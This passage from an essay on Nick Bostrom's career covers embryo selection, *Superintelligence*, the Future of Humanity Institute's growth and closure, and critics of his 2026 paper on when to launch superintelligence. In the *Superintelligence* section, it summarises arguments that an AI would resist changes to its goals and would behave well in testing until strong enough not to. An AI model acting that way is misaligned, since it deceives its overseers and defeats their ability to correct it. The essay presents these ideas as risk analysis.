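where e(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. For two embryos e(n) is about 0.56 and the gain is about 4 points. For ten it is 1.54, which gives 11.5 points. For a hundred it is 2.51, or about 19 points, so ninety more embryos add only seven points or so.

These figures assume that scientists can accurately assess an embryo's genetic prospects, which they could not do in 2014. Later estimates based on real genetic predictors and typical numbers of embryos were roughly 2.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

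They saw much larger possibilities if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select an embryo, derive eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with others to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to Shulman in 2009 and puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations (one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points). The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm from stem cells.

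In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats biological enhancement as one of several paths to superintelligence, alongside AI and brain emulation. He thought it could produce people cleverer than any now alive, but that machines had far more room to improve. Enhancement is also slow, since a child selected as an embryo in 2014 would not be doing research until the late 2030s. The embryo paper supports Sandberg's explanation on this point, because someone who cared mainly about when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive had good reason to work on AI instead.

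### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom begins the argument of *Superintelligence* by comparing humans with other animals. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page on the book, gorillas now depend more on us than on themselves for their survival because we are cleverer, and we could come to depend on machines in the same way. Two theses explain why that would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis, which generalises the paperclip example, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals give a machine similar reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and prevent anyone from changing its goals. Bostrom adds that a machine able to improve itself might quickly pull ahead of every rival. Good behaviour in testing would prove little, since a machine with bad goals would have reason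 to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. He concludes that people must learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, because they may not get a second try.

Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build general AI, was an early critic of Bostrom's argument. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), published in the same journal as Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, he granted that the argument had some logical basis but thought it exaggerated. He complained that Bostrom showed that a terrible outcome was possible and then discussed it as though it were likely. He also thought the danger was specific to machines that maximise a fixed reward, which is only one way to design an intelligent system.

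In reply to the first complaint, one can say that disaster doesn't have to be likely to be worth preparing for. Bostrom wrote in the book that outcomes ranging from extremely good to human extinction all had a significant chance, and a significant chance of extinction is enough to justify a research programme. Still, he titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and made a case for yes, so Goertzel had some grounds for his reading.

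Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who had joined FHI in 2011, supported the point about design. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many jobs do not need a machine with its own goals, and that a collection of specialised AI services could do them more safely. The first popular chatbots fitted this picture fairly well. AI companies have since built agents that pursue long tasks by themselves, which makes Bostrom's worry about goals harder to dismiss.

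The book made him a public figure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a post that thousands of people shared. Bill Gates recommended it too. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later led OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

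This attention may have had an effect Bostrom did not intend. Ough raises the possibility that people such as Altman would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

Musk gave £1 million for AI research in 2015, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation influenced by effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was more than five times what the Martin School had given in nine years. FHI could now choose its own topics. In 2017 it started an AI governance programme under Allan Dafoe, which became its largest team, and it expanded its work on biological risks.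 At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff. The large grants came several years after FHI turned to AI, so they explain the growth of the AI work but not the decision to begin it.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's best-known paper from these prosperous years was about technology in general. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but we cannot put a ball back once it is drawn. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. It was luck that bombs turned out to be physically difficult to build.

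The hypothesis is that devastation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world in which states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will want to do harm. He defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves global output for more than a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, because survivors could recover.

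Most of the controversy was about the remedy. If one person could destroy a city with household materials, only very thorough surveillance could prevent it, and Bostrom described a future in which everyone wears a monitoring device. A government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny, which he had himself given as an example of an existential disaster in 2002. He acknowledged this danger and did not recommend building the system now. The disagreement depends on how likely the urn is to contain a black ball and how likely a state with total surveillance is to abuse it, and nobody can measure either probability well. Someone who thinks abuse is much more likely should prefer to risk a black ball without the surveillance.

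### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers also left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

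In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg writes that bureaucracy gradually suffocated the institute, and recalls that staff needed 308 emails to access one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics and misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

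The turn to AI probably made FHI's relations with the faculty harder. By the end, FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, as saying that the faculty prized papers in prestigious journals, while FHI prized ideas that could improve the world. But FHI had always had unusual interests, and staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. Bostrom said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

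Bostrom's 1996 email became public in January 2023. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The email's disclosure could not have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier, but it may have weakened FHI's position when the faculty considered the contracts.

The university has said little about the closure. Its spokesperson told Cherwell that closing the institute had been a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a statement that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. According to Bostrom, Oxford told him it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it, and when he asked whether the email had played any part, the university said it had not.

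## Did Bostrom change his mind, or only his priorities?

Bostrom still holds most of the transhumanist values he set out around 2000, but he has changed how he weighs safety against speed and future people against present ones. In early 2026, after two decades of warning about existential risk, he seemed to reverse himself when he argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that people now alive should often accept a high chance of catastrophe for the sake of much longer lives. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking", though it is less striking when compared with his early work.

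### Does he still hold transhumanist values?

The label "transhumanist" is weak evidence of whether Bostrom changed his mind. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile published a year after *Superintelligence*, Khatchadourian (2015) called him arguably the leading transhumanist philosopher of the day. But that was the reporter's description, and Bostrom had told Lomeña in 2007 that he was not an activist. His writing about the future he wants is better evidence.

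In *Deep Utopia* (2024), published a few weeks before FHI closed, Bostrom assumes that AI has gone well and considers how people would then live. He wrote it as a week of lectures by a professor called Bostrom. One problem is that machines would do all the work. Bostrom thinks a deeper one is that technology could also remove the practical point of much of our leisure. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a machine might be better than parents at bringing up their children. People could also redesign their own minds to avoid boredom.

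He answers that much of value would survive. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set goals that rule out shortcuts, as a golfer does by agreeing to use clubs, and they could keep up traditions and ties to one another that no machine can maintain for them. This is a much fuller reply to Kass than the FAQ's. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers will think "yuck", which is close to the revulsion that Kass thought deserved respect.

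Bostrom still hopes for a posthuman future. The book doesn't show how much he would risk to reach it, because it is about a world where the danger has already passed.

### Did hope give way to threat?

*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, by the political theorist Apolline Taillandier, examines transhumanist visions, from utopian hopes to warnings of catastrophe. She finds libertarian, liberal and conservative versions. Some transhumanists expected revolutionary change or steady progress through ethical enhancement, while others wanted above all to preserve intelligence and civilisation. She argues that these visions matter because they change which political futures people can imagine.

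Bostrom's politics partly fit a shift in focus from hope to threat. The transhumanists of 1998 wanted wide personal choice over enhancement, but by 2019 Bostrom was describing a world in which everyone wears a monitoring device. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who thinks transhumanists should embrace risk, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded.

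The dates count against a simple change of mood, though. Bostrom was already defending pre-emptive force in 2002, when he was a leading figure in the WTA, and he wrote *Deep Utopia* after his paper on surveillance. He also had a practical reason to stress danger in *Superintelligence*, which would have sounded fearful whatever he hoped for. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said he had wanted to draw attention to a risk that might accompany the most important event in human history, and make some progress on the problem.

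Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers a less innocent explanation in a draft chapter on effective altruism, describing the emphasis on safety as part of a strategy that inverted transhumanism's optimism while promoting the same technologies. The best evidence for this in Bostrom's case is that he changed his wording between 2002 and 2013 in ways that made existential risk easier for outsiders to accept. But he never hid the connection to transhumanism, since he published the 2002 paper in the WTA's journal and kept much of its substance in 2013.

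### Was it one ideology all along?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the harshest case for continuity in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence to transform the world, cosmists want minds to spread through space, and longtermists give priority to the far future. Rationalism here means an online movement for clearer reasoning, and many of its members worry about AI.

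Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build general AI while harming people on the margins of society. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius paraphrases Torres's complaint that the movements in a sense trivialise the suffering of people now alive by giving more importance to trillions of possible posthumans.

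Bostrom's career supports the claim that the movements shared people. He knew Sandberg and Yudkowsky from the Extropian list, and a foundation influenced by effective altruism later paid for much of FHI's work. Some of his writing supports the charge about eugenics. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible causes of a crunch, writing that humanity might eventually evolve to be less intelligent if intellectually talented people kept having fewer children than others. He thought the danger remote, because IQ scores were rising and genetic engineering would arrive long before evolution could do much. Still, he treated other people's fertility as a possible threat to civilisation, which was the eugenicists' central worry. He did not share their remedy, and the FAQ condemns coercive programmes.

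James Hughes, the WTA's former secretary, and Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL idea in 2023, before the *First Monday* paper appeared. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. In 2024 Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in the magazine *Asterisk*, and added that Torres takes thought experiments out of context. These critics are sympathetic to the movements they defend, but they have a point about Bostrom, whose transhumanist impatience conflicts with his longtermist caution over how long to wait for safety.

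Critics have also cited an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996. In a discussion about blunt speech, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He then used a slur to show how others would hear the claim. In an apology posted in January 2023, he called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. But he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and many readers thought he had not withdrawn the claim itself. Torres, who helped publicise the email, presented it as a sign of longtermism's roots in eugenics.

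The email shows that Bostrom made a racist claim in the community where modern transhumanism took shape. Oxford's later verdict in his favour was about him personally and did not address his theories. His case for reducing existential risk does not depend on the racist claim, because *Astronomical Waste* counts all lives equally.

### How much risk is a longer life worth?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is harder to fit into the TESCREAL account, because it counts only people who already exist. The paper responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

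His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

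(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to one third.

The 97% is a break-even point. At a risk of 96%, launching today would be slightly better than never launching, but waiting for the risk to fall might be far better than either. Bostrom titles a table "Acceptable AI-risk", and in his abstract he calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting", but he is judging only by the expected length and quality of existing people's lives. He leaves future generations for later work, along with questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds matter morally. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

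To find the best time to launch, he lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. Waiting has a price, because on his figures each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying every year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400. The best delay is then

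t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the result is negative. For a risk that starts at 50%, the formula gives these answers:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the job is soon done if it is very fast. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which far outweighs the extra chance of dying before the launch. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year would lower it by only about two points, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

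How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on the moral view chosen. *Astronomical Waste* held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years, whereas in this model cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a delay of about six months.

Bostrom then adds complications to this simple model. The best delay gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future. It also gets longer if they are cautious about risk, and few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. It gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. Even with these adjustments, the best delay is generally still short, unless the starting risk is very high or people discount the future steeply.

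Bostrom also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about seventy. If that were true, the best delay for AI would be considerably longer, because the young could lose their normal lifespan and nobody would gain much from living centuries more. He argues that people confuse old age with the pain and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He made the same case against accepting ageing in the dragon fable, and now applies it to AI.

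### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more elaborate model, the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before a system capable of general intelligence exists, safety researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very rapidly for weeks or months after that, then fairly fast for perhaps a year before it slows down. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that stage quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

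Bostrom is wary of pauses that come too early or last too long. A ban might drive research underground or into the military, or require a powerful enforcement system that becomes totalitarian. It might also become permanent, which could be an existential catastrophe by his 2013 definition. He prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. But he admits that nobody's lead is now more than a few months, which leaves little time for the step that is best under his own model. He also suggests that American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

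### The critics and Bostrom's replies

The paper shocked Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. He does not think Bostrom has stopped believing in the danger. He objects that Bostrom makes a case for rushing ahead and then protects himself with "a kind of deniability clause", since Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one about future people until later, when it may be too late.

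Häggström also thinks most people would refuse a gamble anywhere near these odds, even for a thousand years of life. Many care about future generations, and the model leaves out that concern. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Consent is the most serious of these objections, because better numbers would not resolve it. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom himself shows that the old, sick and poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Any date, including never, would force some people to accept a risk or a delay they would not have chosen. A majority vote would not change that, but it would at least take the decision away from a few companies.

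On LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories share influence. If ethics is complicated, he wrote, we may need to analyse one element at a time.

One reader objected that Bostrom's choice of which moral component to analyse settles the conclusion in advance. If humanity may gamble everything on making the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, the reader argued, the rest of the analysis adds nothing. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on possible people in the distant future. He added that his earlier papers started from an impersonal view that was even further from ordinary politics, and asked whether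 his critics would condemn those too. This is a good defence of his method but a weaker one of how he presents the results, because he states the surgery comparison in the abstract and conclusion more confidently than an analysis of one moral component can justify.

Other readers objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death, though whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. This criticism works even on the person-affecting view. Someone who thinks such an outcome likely should demand a much lower risk before launching, whether or not she cares about future generations.

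Bostrom's 2026 paper is weak evidence that he now thinks AI less dangerous, because he tries starting risks from 1% to 99% without saying which is right. In *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, Al-Sibai (2025) quotes interviews from 2019, when he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, and from 2025, when he said the speed of recent progress had impressed him. He had already made the person-affecting argument for speed in 2003, but in 2026 he gave it a whole paper for the first time, while companies were racing to build the technology.

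Another LessWrong reader asked why he had paid so little attention to medical research as another way to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, but said it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he gave as another reason to have any pause as late as possible. In the paper he imagines that we become confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. The research on ageing that he called for in 2005 would, if it succeeded, also allow more time to make AI safe.
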